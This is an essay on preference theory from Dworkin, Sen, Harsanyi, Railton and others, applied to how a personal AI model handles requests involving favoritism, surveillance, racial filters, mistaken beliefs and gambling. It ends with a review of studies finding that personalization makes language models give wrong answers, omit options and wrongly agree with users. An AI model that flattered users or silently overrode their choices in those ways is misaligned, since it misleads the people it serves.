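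Giving each person ten points makes the count fair, but it doesn't help Sweatt, because a racist can spend all ten on keeping him out. If the racist's wish should not count, the reason has to be what he wants. Chang similarly criticizes Dworkin, arguing that counting a wish about another person looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided it shouldn't count. Dworkin partly conceded this, saying that he meant the phrase "double counting" to summarize his argument, not to make it.

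### The Nazi's preference

The underlying argument is about equality. Dworkin imagines a community in which many people love a woman named Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If officials try to satisfy her admirers along with everyone else, she ends up with much more than she otherwise would, even though no rule gives her preferences extra weight.

He then replaces the admirers with a Nazi, who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews fewer, because of who they are. An official who weighs everyone's preferences equally does so because he believes that nobody is entitled to more than anybody else. If he is right, the Nazi's view of justice is false, and officials should work to defeat it, so they can't also have a duty to help fulfill it. The official can stay neutral between a taste for poetry and a taste for push-pin, a children's game, because neither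 includes a view about whose wishes matter, but the Nazi's preference includes one that contradicts the official's reason for counting preferences at all.

Chang doubts that this is strictly a contradiction. An official could think Nazism false, campaign against it, and still give weight to the Nazi's disappointment, much as a town council might count the pleasure people would get from an astrology fair without believing in astrology. But such an official would be strange, because he would take from some people things they need for themselves in order to satisfy a belief he thinks is false, and how much he took would depend on how popular the belief was. Chang also points out that Dworkin's argument is too broad, since it would exclude the wishes of anyone with a rival theory of justice, including followers of John Rawls, whose theory is egalitarian.

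Chang therefore bases the exclusion on equal concern for everyone, the ideal that makes counting preferences attractive. If we add up preferences to show equal concern, a wish that denies it to somebody doesn't belong in the sum. Hare would not have accepted this, because he thought equal concern meant weighing each desire by its strength, whatever it is for. The argument will persuade only people who already see equal concern as the purpose of adding up preferences. But it explains why the Nazi's wish seems objectionable in a way that an equally strong wish for a theater does not.

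### Family, charity and conviction

A reader named Michael Winger objected that welfare programs, and charity of any kind, must depend on external preferences. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books that he had meant only that the popularity of external preferences can't justify a policy. He didn't think such preferences were bad, and he said that nobody could be a liberal without having some. A fair welfare program is just as fair in a country where most people resent it, although it will be harder to pass.

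Hart raised a similar case. He suggested that liberals with nothing personal to gain brought about the 1967 repeal of England's laws against gay relationships, and he asked how counting their wishes could have wronged anyone. Dworkin answered that the liberals had argued that the law was unjust, not that many people like them wanted it repealed, and that their argument would have been just as good if hardly any straight people had agreed with it.

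This answer suits moral convictions better than it suits love, because a father who wants his daughter to get well isn't making an argument about justice. Harsanyi at first counted concern for family and friends among the personal preferences that go into social utility. According to Chang, he later accepted Dworkin's view that all external preferences should be excluded. To see why he might have, suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug that two girls need equally, and one has eleven devoted relatives while the other is an orphan. If the doctors counted the relatives' wishes, the orphan would lose the drug because she has no family to want it for her.

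That is a good reason for the doctors to disregard the relatives' wishes, but not for the relatives to care less. A person or an AI they ask for help should not hesitate to look up the visiting hours or find them a second opinion.

### Moral views about one's own life

Dworkin went further and said that some preferences about one's own consumption should not count either. A person may want less of something only so that others can have more, and Dworkin thought this preference was "parasitic upon external preferences."

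Chang illustrates the consequences with an ascetic who lives on very little to leave more for other people. If his reason doesn't count, a planner would have to treat his small appetite as an error and try to get him to consume more. Similarly, if a woman spends an hour a week sorting her recycling out of conviction, the planner would count the hour as wasted and have grounds to discourage her, even by force if that took few enough resources. Dworkin surely wanted neither result. Kaplow and Shavell, two legal scholars who defend welfarism, add the case of an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the fee alone but does so because she enjoys pleasing an audience. They say Dworkin's theory implies that she shouldn't perform.

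Chang's fix is to exclude moral views only when they are demands on how others live. Moral views about one's own life count like any other personal preference. A town should consider a man's preference not to walk past pornography on his way to work, but it should disregard his wish that his neighbors not read it in private. Similarly, an assistant should help a vegan plan her meals without asking whether her reasons are selfish, but it shouldn't quietly remove the meat from a grocery order she shares with her roommates.

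Another of Dworkin's examples is a problem for this repair. A white student says he has no opinion about where Black people should study and simply prefers white classmates. This sounds like a preference about his own life. Dworkin replied that such tastes usually grow out of contempt or racist politics, and that where prejudice is common no one can measure the innocent part separately. The student also differs from the recycler, who can sort her trash without anybody else giving anything up, because he can have an all-white class only if the school turns someone away. We therefore have to ask who would lose something if a wish were granted, as well as whose life the wish is about.

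### The prude, the lewd man and the book

In the cases so far, some people's external preferences have made other people worse off. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, found a problem that arises even when everybody agrees. He started from the modest idea that some matters are a person's own business, such as whether they sleep on their back or belly, whatever the neighbors prefer. He then combined it with the *Pareto principle*, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better for society.

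His example has two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. One man is a prude who would like nobody to read it, and the other is a lewd man who would most like the prude to read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| The lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

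Two sources help explain the middle column. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's account, in which the prude would rather read the book himself than have the lewd man read it, because he thinks it less dangerous in his own hands. The lewd man would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy corrupting the prude more. In Econlib's version, he would settle for reading it himself and getting some ideas for his love life.

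Now compare the outcomes two at a time:

1. If the choice is between the lewd man reading the book and nobody reading it, only his own reading is at stake. He would rather read it, so his reading it is better than nobody reading it.
2. If the choice is between nobody reading it and the prude reading it, only the prude's own reading is at stake. He would rather not, so nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it.
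3. If the choice is between the prude reading it and the lewd man reading it, both men prefer that the prude read it. By the Pareto principle, this is better.

The first two comparisons put the lewd man's reading at the top and the prude's at the bottom, but the third puts the prude's reading above the lewd man's. The ranking is therefore circular, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it.

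External preferences cause the circle. If each man cared only about his own reading, the lewd man would read the book and the prude would be happy not to. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle can't always hold, because it sometimes favors outcomes that people want only out of a wish to manage each other.

### Protections that people can waive

Chang prefers a solution from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who held that people may trade away such rights. If the prude and the lewd man both want the prude to read the book, they can make a deal, and it seems rather illiberal to stop them. Sen objected that the lewd man could hardly check that the prude was reading it, and that either man might refuse the deal because he believes in minding his own business. Chang accepts that one of them might refuse, but a man who refuses doesn't prefer the deal, all things considered, so there is no unanimous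 preference for society to override.

Kaplow and Shavell, whom Chang quotes at length, extended Sen's problem to argue that no notion of fairness should have weight of its own when we assess laws. They argue that if we judge policies partly by something other than how well off each person is, such as whether the preferences behind them deserve to count, then in some possible case we will have to choose a policy that leaves everyone worse off. For example, a rule that ignored external preferences would give the book to the lewd man, although both he and the prude would rather it went to the prude.

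Chang answers that fairness settles conflicts between people, and these cases involve no conflict. He treats a fairness principle as a protection that a person can invoke when others want to make her worse off to satisfy their wishes about her, and can waive when she would gain from the change. Because she can waive it, the principle never forces a loss on everyone.

Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a small change in what one person gets could decide whether other people's motives matter. If a reform benefits everybody, including one woman who gains a penny, Chang would approve it without asking about anyone's motives. If she lost a penny instead, he would ask whether the others gain only because of their external preferences. But a small difference in an offer can also decide whether a seller accepts it, and we still don't let the buyer take the goods if the seller declines. The two versions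 of the reform differ in the same way, because the woman would consent only to the one that leaves her a penny better off.

A waiver counts for less if the person didn't understand it or had no real choice, and Chang deliberately excludes such cases by assuming that people know what they want. A more basic difficulty is that a personal assistant usually hears from only one of the people involved. The lewd man's assistant can help him write the prude a tempting offer, but only the prude can accept it.

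### Favoring friends

Dworkin's argument applies to officials who divide things among citizens and owe each of them equal concern. A user choosing a birthday present for her niece has no such duty to other people. Most external preferences that users bring to an assistant are like hers, and the assistant should help with them. It can find a tutor for a user's brother or draft a glowing reference for a friend who deserves one, without raising the interests of other people.

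Suppose the same user sits on a scholarship committee and asks the assistant to score forty applications, then to add a few points to her nephew's. The money isn't hers, and the other thirty-nine applicants applied expecting the committee to judge them by the same standard. In this role she is very nearly Dworkin's official. The assistant should score the applications as they stand and decline to raise her nephew's score. It could also offer to write a short note to the committee explaining that she should step aside from his case.

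Many requests fall between these two. A manager who wants to hire her old roommate may know more about how hard the roommate works than a résumé could show, which is useful to the firm. The assistant can help her explain this to her colleagues, so that they have a chance to disagree. It shouldn't help her write a job description that only the roommate could meet and then present the search as open.

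### Watching a partner or an adult child

The prude's wish to control what somebody else reads has common modern equivalents. A man asks his assistant to read his wife's messages and tell him whom she is seeing. A mother wants software that shows her where her 22-year-old daughter is at all times and which websites she visits. He may be acting out of jealousy, and she out of fear and love, but both requests are about how another adult lives.

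Chang's idea of a waivable protection is most useful here. The daughter can agree to share her location while she hikes alone, as long as she knows about the sharing and can turn it off. Millions of families have some arrangement like that. An assistant can help the mother propose such an arrangement, or explain to both of them how the phone's sharing settings work. It should refuse to install anything secretly or to guess the daughter's password, even if the mother pays the phone bill, because paying gives her a say over the phone plan but doesn't let her waive her daughter's privacy.

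Real danger can change what an assistant should do. If the daughter has a history of overdoses and hasn't answered for two days, the assistant should help the mother call the daughter's friends, the building manager and, if necessary, the police. These steps respond to a particular emergency, and the daughter will learn about them afterward. It is much harder to use a single emergency to justify a hidden program that reports on her every day for years.

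Persuasion is usually fine too. The assistant can help the mother who wants her son back in church write him a letter, and make it as moving as she likes, because he can choose not to read it. An assistant that refused to help anyone who disapproved of how a relative lived would be no help with a large part of family life.

### Choosing people by race

Requests to select people by race are the hardest to classify, because the same words can express a choice the law protects or one it forbids. Suppose three users each ask an assistant to show them only white people. One is looking for dates, one has an apartment to rent, and one needs a plumber.

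In the United States, people may legally consider race when choosing whom to date or marry. The Supreme Court struck down state bans on interracial marriage in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), but people remain free not to marry across racial lines. Landlords have less freedom, because the Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids most of them to refuse a tenant because of race. The act exempts some small buildings where the owner lives, but even those owners may not advertise a racial preference. The older Civil Rights Act of 1866 bars racial refusals without any such exemption. It also gives everyone the same right to make contracts that white citizens have. Its wording covers a plumber whom a homeowner won't hire because of his race, but he would have trouble proving discrimination because she doesn't have to explain why she never called.

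The law makes a similar distinction for choices about who lives or works in a person's home. In 2012, a federal appeals court ruled that the Fair Housing Act doesn't apply to choosing a roommate, because few relationships are closer than the one between people who share a kitchen and a bathroom. In *Runyon v. McCrary* (1976), the Supreme Court held that private schools could not turn away children because they were Black. Justice Lewis Powell wrote in a concurring opinion that the ruling might not apply to hiring a babysitter or a private tutor.

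One reason for this pattern is what enforcement would involve. A court can order a landlord to rent to a family and leave the rest of his life much as it was, but no decent court could order a woman to go to dinner with someone. The family also stands to lose more. It needs somewhere to live, and may find nothing if most landlords in the city share his prejudice, while a man whom one woman won't date has lost a chance with somebody who didn't want him. Many such refusals can still add up to a lonely life, but we accept that because the alternative would give other people a claim on a woman's body and affections.

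Dworkin would say the dating preference may still depend on contempt as much as the white student's preference about classmates does. But an assistant can't tell contempt from a wish to share a language or holidays, and the choice is the user's to make. It should apply the filter she asks for without a lecture, perhaps mentioning that she can also search by language or religion if that is closer to what she wants. It should not apply a racial filter unless she asks. An assistant that learns from her clicks might gradually stop showing her Black men, turning a habit she might be ashamed of into a rule she never chose. She couldn't object, because she wouldn't know the assistant had left them out.

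The assistant should decline the landlord's filter and tell him that it is illegal, since some people who rent out one apartment don't know the rules. It can offer to check every applicant's income and references in the same way. If he then asks it to sort the applicants by first name or previous neighborhood, it should decline that too, because he has already said what the sorting is for. It should give the homeowner much the same answer and help compare plumbers by price, reviews and how soon they can come.

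The landlord may repeat the Texas committee's argument and say that he has nothing against Black tenants himself but that the family upstairs would move out. The Supreme Court dealt with a version of this argument in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites. It ruled that a state could not take a child from a divorced mother because her new husband was of a different race. "Private biases may be outside the reach of the law," the Court said, but the law can't put them into effect. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), it had already held that state courts could not enforce agreements among homeowners to keep Black families out. Those rulings bind governments, not software companies. Still, an assistant that screened out Black applicants to please the family upstairs would be putting that family's bias into effect, which the Court barred state courts from doing for the homeowners.

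A rule against ever considering race would also be too simple. A Black woman might ask for a Black therapist because she is tired of explaining certain experiences before she can talk about them. Her request concerns the quality of the help she will get and expresses no contempt for anyone. Therapy is also at least as personal a relationship as the tutoring Powell had in mind. The assistant should help her look. If a white user asked for a white therapist, the assistant would know less about his reasons, but he too would be choosing someone to confide in, and it should probably help him as well.

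## Preferences that rest on mistakes or missing information

The woman who wants to move her savings is trying to keep her money safe, but she has chosen an uninsured account because she thinks it is insured. Her request therefore doesn't serve her own aim. The arguments against counting malicious or external preferences don't apply to her, because she wishes nobody harm and isn't trying to run anyone else's life.

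In Harsanyi's terms, her manifest preference is for the new account and her true preference is for the old one. In Sen and Williams, he lists several causes of such a gap. An assistant is best placed to correct false beliefs, and it can also check arithmetic, but it can do less about strong emotion. A man who has just lost his job and wants to sell his house tonight may know every relevant fact and still need to sleep before he decides.

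### The wrong drug for pneumonia

Harsanyi's clearest example, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, is Ron, a man with a bad case of pneumonia. Drug A is the best treatment and drug B would do very little against his type of pneumonia, but Ron believes B is best. His actual preference is therefore for B, but his informed preference is for A, because he would choose A if he knew the medical facts. Harsanyi calls an actual preference *mistaken* when it disagrees with the informed one.

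Ron wants B only to get well, so a doctor who recommends A is correcting his choice by his own standard. Suppose instead that he turned down A because its capsules contain pork gelatin, which his religion forbids. Then he might not be mistaken, and the most useful thing to tell him would be that A also comes as a tablet.

Harsanyi adds a moral reason for judging people's interests by their own informed preferences. He says it would be wrong to ask a competent adult to live by somebody else's values.

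He also admits in a footnote that nobody has direct access to the correct facts. Anyone working out what Ron would want if he were informed has to use the best information they have, which may include errors. Ron uses his own information and concludes that his informed preference is for B. So two observers who disagree about the medicine will also disagree about what Ron "really" wants.

An assistant can also be mistaken or lack information. It may have read last year's terms for the saver's new account, and the bank may have joined the insurance program since. If the assistant leaves the money where it is without telling her, nobody will notice the error, but if it explains what it believes and why, she can point out that the terms have changed.

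Having more information is also different from having different tastes. The philosopher James Griffin described someone who dislikes caviar now but would love it after training his palate, which seemed to imply that he has an informed preference for caviar. Harsanyi answered that the man has an informed preference for eating caviar with a trained palate, but not for eating it tonight. An assistant ordering his dinner should therefore not order caviar, though it could mention that people sometimes come to like it.

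### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

A single fact would correct Ron's choice, but some mistakes take more than that to correct. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. She would need to know what years of living with him would be like. Philosophers have tried to allow for such cases with *full-information accounts* of a person's good. Norlin's (1995) review summarizes them this way: what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in imagination as well as intellect, her situation and the lives open to her.

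Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, proposed one version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He described a procedure that he called *cognitive psychotherapy*:

1. Take one of the person's desires, such as a young man's wish to become a lawyer.
2. Gather the facts about what would probably happen if he satisfied it and if he didn't.
3. Have him picture those results as vividly as he can, repeatedly and over a reasonable period, with nobody praising, scolding or rewarding him.
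4. See which desires remain. Those that survive are rational, and those that fade are not.

If the young man wants to practice law only because he mistakenly thinks his parents would be ashamed of any other career, the wish should weaken as he comes to understand that they wouldn't be.

Harsanyi objected to treating the procedure's result as final. A drug user's craving might survive any amount of vivid reflection, even though he has concluded that he would be better off without it. Harsanyi would rely on the drug user's considered judgment about his own interests.

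Peter Railton's version, published in 1986, comes closer to this. It separates the person who has the information from the person who has to live with the choice:

1. Start with the actual person, in her actual situation.
2. Imagine a second version of her who knows everything about herself and her circumstances, can picture it all vividly, and makes no errors of reasoning.
3. Ask this adviser what she would want the *actual* person to want. What the adviser would like for herself doesn't matter.
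4. Whatever she would want the actual person to want is good for that person.

Railton's example is a traveler named Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The third step is there because an adviser who knows everything has different needs from the person she advises. For example, she would want her lost counterpart to have a map even though she had no use for one herself.

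Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that this adviser can't reasonably want me to want something that would be irrational for me to want, given what I know. I must be able to come to the desire rationally, so what she can recommend depends on what she could reliably convey to me. An AI that knows a great deal is in much the same position. It may be right that Ron needs drug A, but he would be foolish to change his medication on its recommendation until he has some reason to believe it is right.

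### Knowing what every life is like

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. Suppose the adviser has to compare a life as a parent with a life in a monastery. Descriptions won't be enough, because someone can read a good deal about parenthood and still not know what it is like. The adviser would have to experience each life.

If an adviser lives several possible lives one after another, the first will affect how she experiences the second. Some lives also depend on not knowing about others. A woman who grew up in a closed religious community may find it satisfying partly because she has never seriously imagined leaving, and an adviser who remembers ten other lives can't experience it the same way. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but an adviser with a different temperament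 might rank the same remembered lives differently.

Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in a 1995 paper that Norlin reviews. She argued that how a life strikes someone depends on their personality, and that the traits that let them appreciate one life may keep them from appreciating another, so no single person could appreciate every life.

Defenders can reply that most decisions don't require a survey of every possible life. The saver's adviser needs to know only about deposit insurance and how the saver would feel if she lost her money. This reply works well for decisions about bank accounts and antibiotics, but much less well for a user who asks whether to have a child. An assistant can tell him about costs, sleep and other parents' experiences, but it has no basis for telling him that he would want a child if he were fully informed.

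Rosati also doubted that we should defer to the informed self even if it could exist. Norlin reports her view that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. A shy man may want to become bolder, but an adviser built from his present motives might overlook that wish and recommend a quiet life. Gerald Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals are already part of their motives, so the adviser would take the wish into account. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much weight an ideal should get against a lifetime of contrary habits. An assistant with a much longer record of a user's habits than of his ideals could easily get the balance wrong.

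### Information that changes the person

The philosopher J. David Velleman found a problem in Brandt's call for vividness. The same fact can come as a number, a photograph or a metaphor, and people respond to these differently. A smoker might keep smoking after reading a table of death rates but throw away his cigarettes after seeing a picture of a diseased lung. Both are accurate, so the question of what he would desire if he were informed may have no definite answer until somebody chooses how to inform him.

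No wording is perfectly neutral, but some wordings clearly push the user toward or away from a choice. An assistant could tell the saver that the new account "lacks federal deposit insurance," but that is probably too dry for someone who has never thought about bank failures. Telling her that she "could lose everything" could frighten her out of a choice she would be happy with. The assistant could instead tell her that if the company failed, the government would not repay her, and that such failures are rare but do happen.

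Another philosopher, Don Loeb, worried that so much knowledge would change a person until it was unclear why her wishes should matter to her former self. Someone who vividly grasped all the world's suffering might stop caring about her garden, but we wouldn't conclude that gardening had never been good for her. Sobel suggested that an adviser used to knowing everything might see her ordinary self as many of us see the prospect of severe brain damage, and might even think that self better off dead.

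Railton's third step helps a little, since the adviser is choosing for somebody else. But if the knowledge has warped her judgment, her advice will be warped too. A better reply is to require only the relevant facts, as Harsanyi does, rather than full information. The facts relevant to a savings account, for example, are unlikely to demoralize anyone.

### Well informed and still terrible

David Hume wrote in the 1730s that it is not contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger." But he allowed that we can call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person has chosen a method that won't get them what they want. Ron makes the second mistake. The man with the grudge against his former colleague knows exactly what his message will do to her, so he makes neither mistake.

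This is a serious objection to the idea that information makes people good, but a weaker one to a full-information account of what is good *for a person*, because that account doesn't cover what he may do to someone else, which needs separate arguments. Telling the man how badly such messages can affect people is worth trying, because he may not have thought about it, though it might also encourage him.

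Harsanyi was inclined to disqualify more preferences than Hume would allow. He thought that the more pointless a behavior looks, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance, and he included the man who counts blades of grass. But a retired man who counts grass knowing what else he could do with his afternoons isn't mistaken about any fact. Disqualifying his preference only because it looks pointless would replace his idea of a worthwhile life with someone else's, which Harsanyi had said must not happen.

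### Setting aside the bad choices

Economists have approached the same problem through people's choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel start from the awkward fact that people choose differently in different conditions. They describe each choice by the set of available options, X, and by the conditions, d, such as the order of the options or the wording on the page. One option, x, then ranks above another, y, if the person never chooses y in any situation where both are available:

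x P* y if and only if y is not chosen from X under d, for every (X, d) that contains both x and y.

Suppose the saver picks the new account when one version of a bank's website doesn't mention the insurance, and the old account when another version states it plainly. Since she has chosen each account over the other, P* ranks neither above the other.

Bernheim and Rangel would then look for evidence, beyond the choices themselves, that she misunderstood her options in one of the two cases. If a short quiz shows that she wrongly believed the new account was insured, they can remove that choice from the data. That leaves only her choice of the old account, so the old account now ranks higher. Removing suspect choices can settle comparisons that the full record leaves open. One of their examples is an American visitor to London who knows that cars drive on the left but looks the wrong way and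 steps in front of a bus, which nobody takes as evidence that he wanted to be hit.

The method leaves the options unranked when there is no good evidence of error, which is a strength. But its results depend heavily on who decides what counts as an error. A bank that wanted to sell the new account, for example, could try to dismiss the saver's other choice as a panicked response to a scary sentence.

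### Is there a rational chooser inside?

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that this style of welfare economics treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist's job is then to correct for the shell and recover what the agent inside wants. They objected that psychology gives us no reason to think such an agent exists.

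Their main example is set in a cafeteria, where Joe takes whichever dessert is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. SuperReasoner is an imaginary person with the same feelings as Joe but perfect memory, attention, logic and self-control. His choice might also change with the display, perhaps because he feels more like cake when he sees cake first. That would not be an error of reasoning, so removing Joe's errors would not reveal the one stable preference that an economist might say the display had distorted.

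Bernheim and Rangel can partly answer this objection because they define what is better for people directly from their choices, without claiming that a coherent set of preferences lies behind those choices. The objection still applies when they discard a choice as mistaken, because they then have to say what it was a mistake about.

The saver's mistake is easy to identify because she has a false belief about a bank's insurance, which we can check without any theory of her inner self. Joe has no false belief about the cake. The argument made by Infante and his coauthors is therefore persuasive about Joe, but it doesn't rule out correcting plain factual errors. An assistant can tell the saver that she is wrong about the insurance. If it switched Joe's cake to fruit because it had worked out what he "really" wanted, it would be inventing the preference.

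### Telling people before overriding them

Philosophers and economists rely on hypothetical choices partly because they can't talk to everyone. An official who sets the default contribution for a million pension accounts has to guess what savers would choose if they understood the tax rules. A personalized AI is already talking with the person whose preference is in doubt, so it can give her the missing fact and then find out what she wants.

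The objections to full-information accounts are also weakest here. An assistant can be confident that a user is mistaken mainly when her aim is clear and the relevant fact is easy to check, and it can usually tell her such a fact in a sentence. When the missing knowledge would take years of experience to acquire, the assistant can't convey it or know what she would choose once she had it. In both cases, the assistant has little justification for acting on her informed preference without telling her.

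Asking the user a question also interrupts her, so the AI should weigh the interruption against the loss it could prevent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she is mistaken, and that acting on the mistake would lose her the equivalent of $50. The expected loss from doing as she asks is then 0.10 × $50 = $5. If a question would reliably reveal the mistake, it is worth asking whenever she would pay less than $5 to avoid the interruption. If it would work only half the time, perhaps because she skims her messages, the limit falls to $2.50.

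The assistant could also skip the question and do what it thinks she would want. Say that this costs her 20 if she wasn't mistaken after all, and that a question costs her 1 and always works. The expected losses are then:

| Chance that she is mistaken | Do as she asked | Act on its own guess | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 18 | 1 |
| 50% | 25 | 10 | 1 |
| 90% | 45 | 2 | 1 |

Asking does best in every row. Acting on the guess would do better only if the chance of a mistake were above 95%, and even then the figures make it look better than it is. That chance is the assistant's own estimate, which could be badly off, and the table leaves out how the saver would feel on learning that software had overruled her about her own money.

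The same arithmetic is a reason not to ask questions constantly. Suppose an agent makes 200 routine payments a month, and each has a 0.1% chance of being a 50-unit mistake. If each question causes one unit of annoyance, asking about every payment would cause 200 units of annoyance to prevent an expected loss of 10. The user would also stop reading the questions, and might then approve the transfer to the uninsured account along with the electricity bill.

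Telling users they are mistaken doesn't always change their minds. Ron may not believe that drug B won't help, which is reasonable if his doctor mentioned B last week. The assistant can show him its source and suggest that he call the doctor or a pharmacist before he takes anything. Harsanyi thought that people are generally free to refuse to help someone do what they believe is against his interests, though they may not use force to stop him except in extreme cases. The assistant therefore has no duty to order drug B while the question is open, but it must tell Ron that it hasn't ordered it, since he might otherwise wait for it to arrive.

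### People who would rather not know

Some users don't want the information, often because they already have it. An experienced investor who moves cash into an uninsured fund doesn't need a paragraph about deposit insurance every month. She can say so once, and the assistant should remember.

Others prefer not to know. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, decline the test that would tell them whether they will develop it. On a crude reading of the informed-preference view, this is a mistake because they are choosing without a highly relevant fact. Harsanyi thought people generally don't want to live in a fool's paradise, but he let each person's own informed preferences determine how much a pleasure based on false beliefs should count. The same could hold for peace of mind that depends on not knowing. Railton's adviser, who knows the test result,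 might well want her actual counterpart never to hear it.

Nobody can check a preference not to know something by informing the person, since that would destroy the ignorance she wants to keep. An assistant can only ask in general terms and ahead of time. Before it reads a user's genetic report, it can ask whether there are conditions she doesn't want to hear about. If it waits until it has found something, the question will reveal that there is a finding.

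Suppose the saver says, "No warnings, just move it." She is probably thinking of the usual boilerplate about risk, and hasn't considered that the assistant might know a specific reason the transfer would defeat her purpose. One sentence about the insurance takes her a few seconds to read, and she would very likely be angry later if the assistant had left it out. If she still wants the transfer after reading it, the assistant should make it, because her preference no longer rests on a mistake.

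A user's wish not to know also carries less weight when other people bear the risk. A man can decline to hear about his own cholesterol, but if his assistant learns of a recall on his car's brakes, it should tell him even if he has asked it to stop passing on bad news, because his passengers haven't agreed to go without the warning.

### Does personalization make answers less accurate?

All of this assumes that the assistant is right about the facts. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether adapting to a user's preferences makes models less accurate. They gave fourteen language models multiple-choice questions from three standard tests of knowledge and common sense, with and without a stated preference, such as one for concise answers. The dataset has 7,200 examples. Their main measure, the *breakage rate*,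 is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the preference but gets wrong with it.

The rate was about 5% for the best models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B, 11.5% for GPT-4o mini, and 26% for Mistral 7B, a small open model. At 5%, a user who asks twenty questions the model could have answered correctly will get about one wrong answer because of her preference. The harm depended on the preference. On hard questions, a request for brevity sometimes cut short the reasoning the model needed. On short questions about common misconceptions, requests for context or practical examples did more harm than requests for clarity.

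These figures probably overstate the loss of knowledge. Personalized answers more often failed to name one of the lettered options, which counted as an error even if the content was sound. The breakage rate also excludes questions that a model got right only with the preference. Okite and colleagues also found a fairly simple remedy, in which one model answers the question without access to the preference and a second edits the answer to suit the user. For Llama 3 70B, this cut the breakage rate from 5.6% to just over 1%.

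Newer results are mixed. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added user profiles to questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking, and accuracy fell by up to 4.3% in the three models they report. The profiles had a much larger effect on what the models left out. When users asked for advice, GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the options useful to them without a profile, but only 34.2% with one. These omissions may matter more than the occasional wrong answer, because users can't ask about options they have never heard of.

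In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used small models to simulate students and test how personalization affects learning. Each simulated student questioned a larger model, which acted as its teacher, about unfamiliar facts and then took a test. Students whose teacher had access to a user's chat history scored 10.5% lower on average than students whose teacher did not. The effect on real students could be smaller, because they might notice errors that a small model would miss, or larger, because they might trust a familiar assistant more.

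Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found no such general effect across nine models. On factual questions, models gave wrong answers because the user disputed the answer, and adding a user profile made little difference. When people asked for personal advice, a profile even seemed to help. A judging model rated the personalized reply as more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 26.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. An assistant with a profile of its user may therefore be more likely to say that the user is asking the wrong question.

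Some of the disagreement comes from what each team put in the profile. Kelley and Riedl used age, education and personality traits, while Sun and colleagues used past conversations, which can contain the user's own mistakes. Opinions can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that a matching profile made fourteen models about 7 percentage points more likely to wrongly agree with users. Models are also poor at judging when a stored preference is irrelevant. In one test in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people correctly ignored an irrelevant preference 86% of the time, while models did so 6% to 38% of the time, and the more capable models did worse.

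Most of these models are older or smaller than the ones people now use, so the exact figures will soon be out of date. The two-stage remedy should stay useful longer, because it doesn't depend on how large the error is. An assistant can look up whether an account is insured before it consults its stored information about the saver, then use that information to decide how to explain the answer.

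## Wishes that harm the person who has them

One Friday night, three people each ask an assistant to move $200 into an online casino account. A nurse has made the same transfer every night for a month, although she no longer enjoys playing and feels unable to stop. An accountant sincerely decided on Monday to give up gambling, but tonight he wants to play. A widower sets aside $200 a month for blackjack. He loses most of it, so he will have less money in old age, but he thinks the evenings are worth it.

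All three know the odds, so the assistant can't help by correcting a false belief, as it could for the saver. The nurse is acting under *compulsion*. The accountant is acting against his own better judgment, which is called *weakness of will*. The widower has made a considered choice to accept a harm. Serving all three would feed the nurse's compulsion, while refusing all three would spoil the widower's evenings.

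### What an addict wants

Harsanyi used drug addiction to test his view that a person's good depends on their informed preferences. An addict has reasons to quit, because the habit weakens his control over his life and may ruin his health, work and family. He also has reasons to continue, because he may enjoy the drug very much and would find withdrawal unpleasant. As in his reply to Brandt, Harsanyi left the decision to the addict's careful judgment.

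If the addict concludes that he would be better off without the drug but gives in whenever he feels the urge, Harsanyi counts the wish to quit as his real preference, at least if he seems serious about it, for example because he is willing to seek medical help. The accountant is in much the same position. But if the addict considers the facts carefully and decides to keep the habit, Harsanyi says we have to accept that decision too.

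Harsanyi applied the same rule to patients who risk becoming addicted to painkillers. He expected most of them to want the drugs, but Sigmund Freud refused any strong painkiller during his last illness, saying, "I prefer to think in torment than not to be able to think clearly." By Harsanyi's standard, this refusal wasn't a mistake, because Freud knew what he was giving up and why, though a doctor who cared only about his comfort would have called it one.

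Harsanyi called some preferences *spurious* and thought they should not count as real preferences. One kind comes from compulsion, as when someone washes his hands dozens of times a day against his own deeper wishes. Another comes from self-deception, as when people pretend to like something fashionable until they convince themselves that they do.

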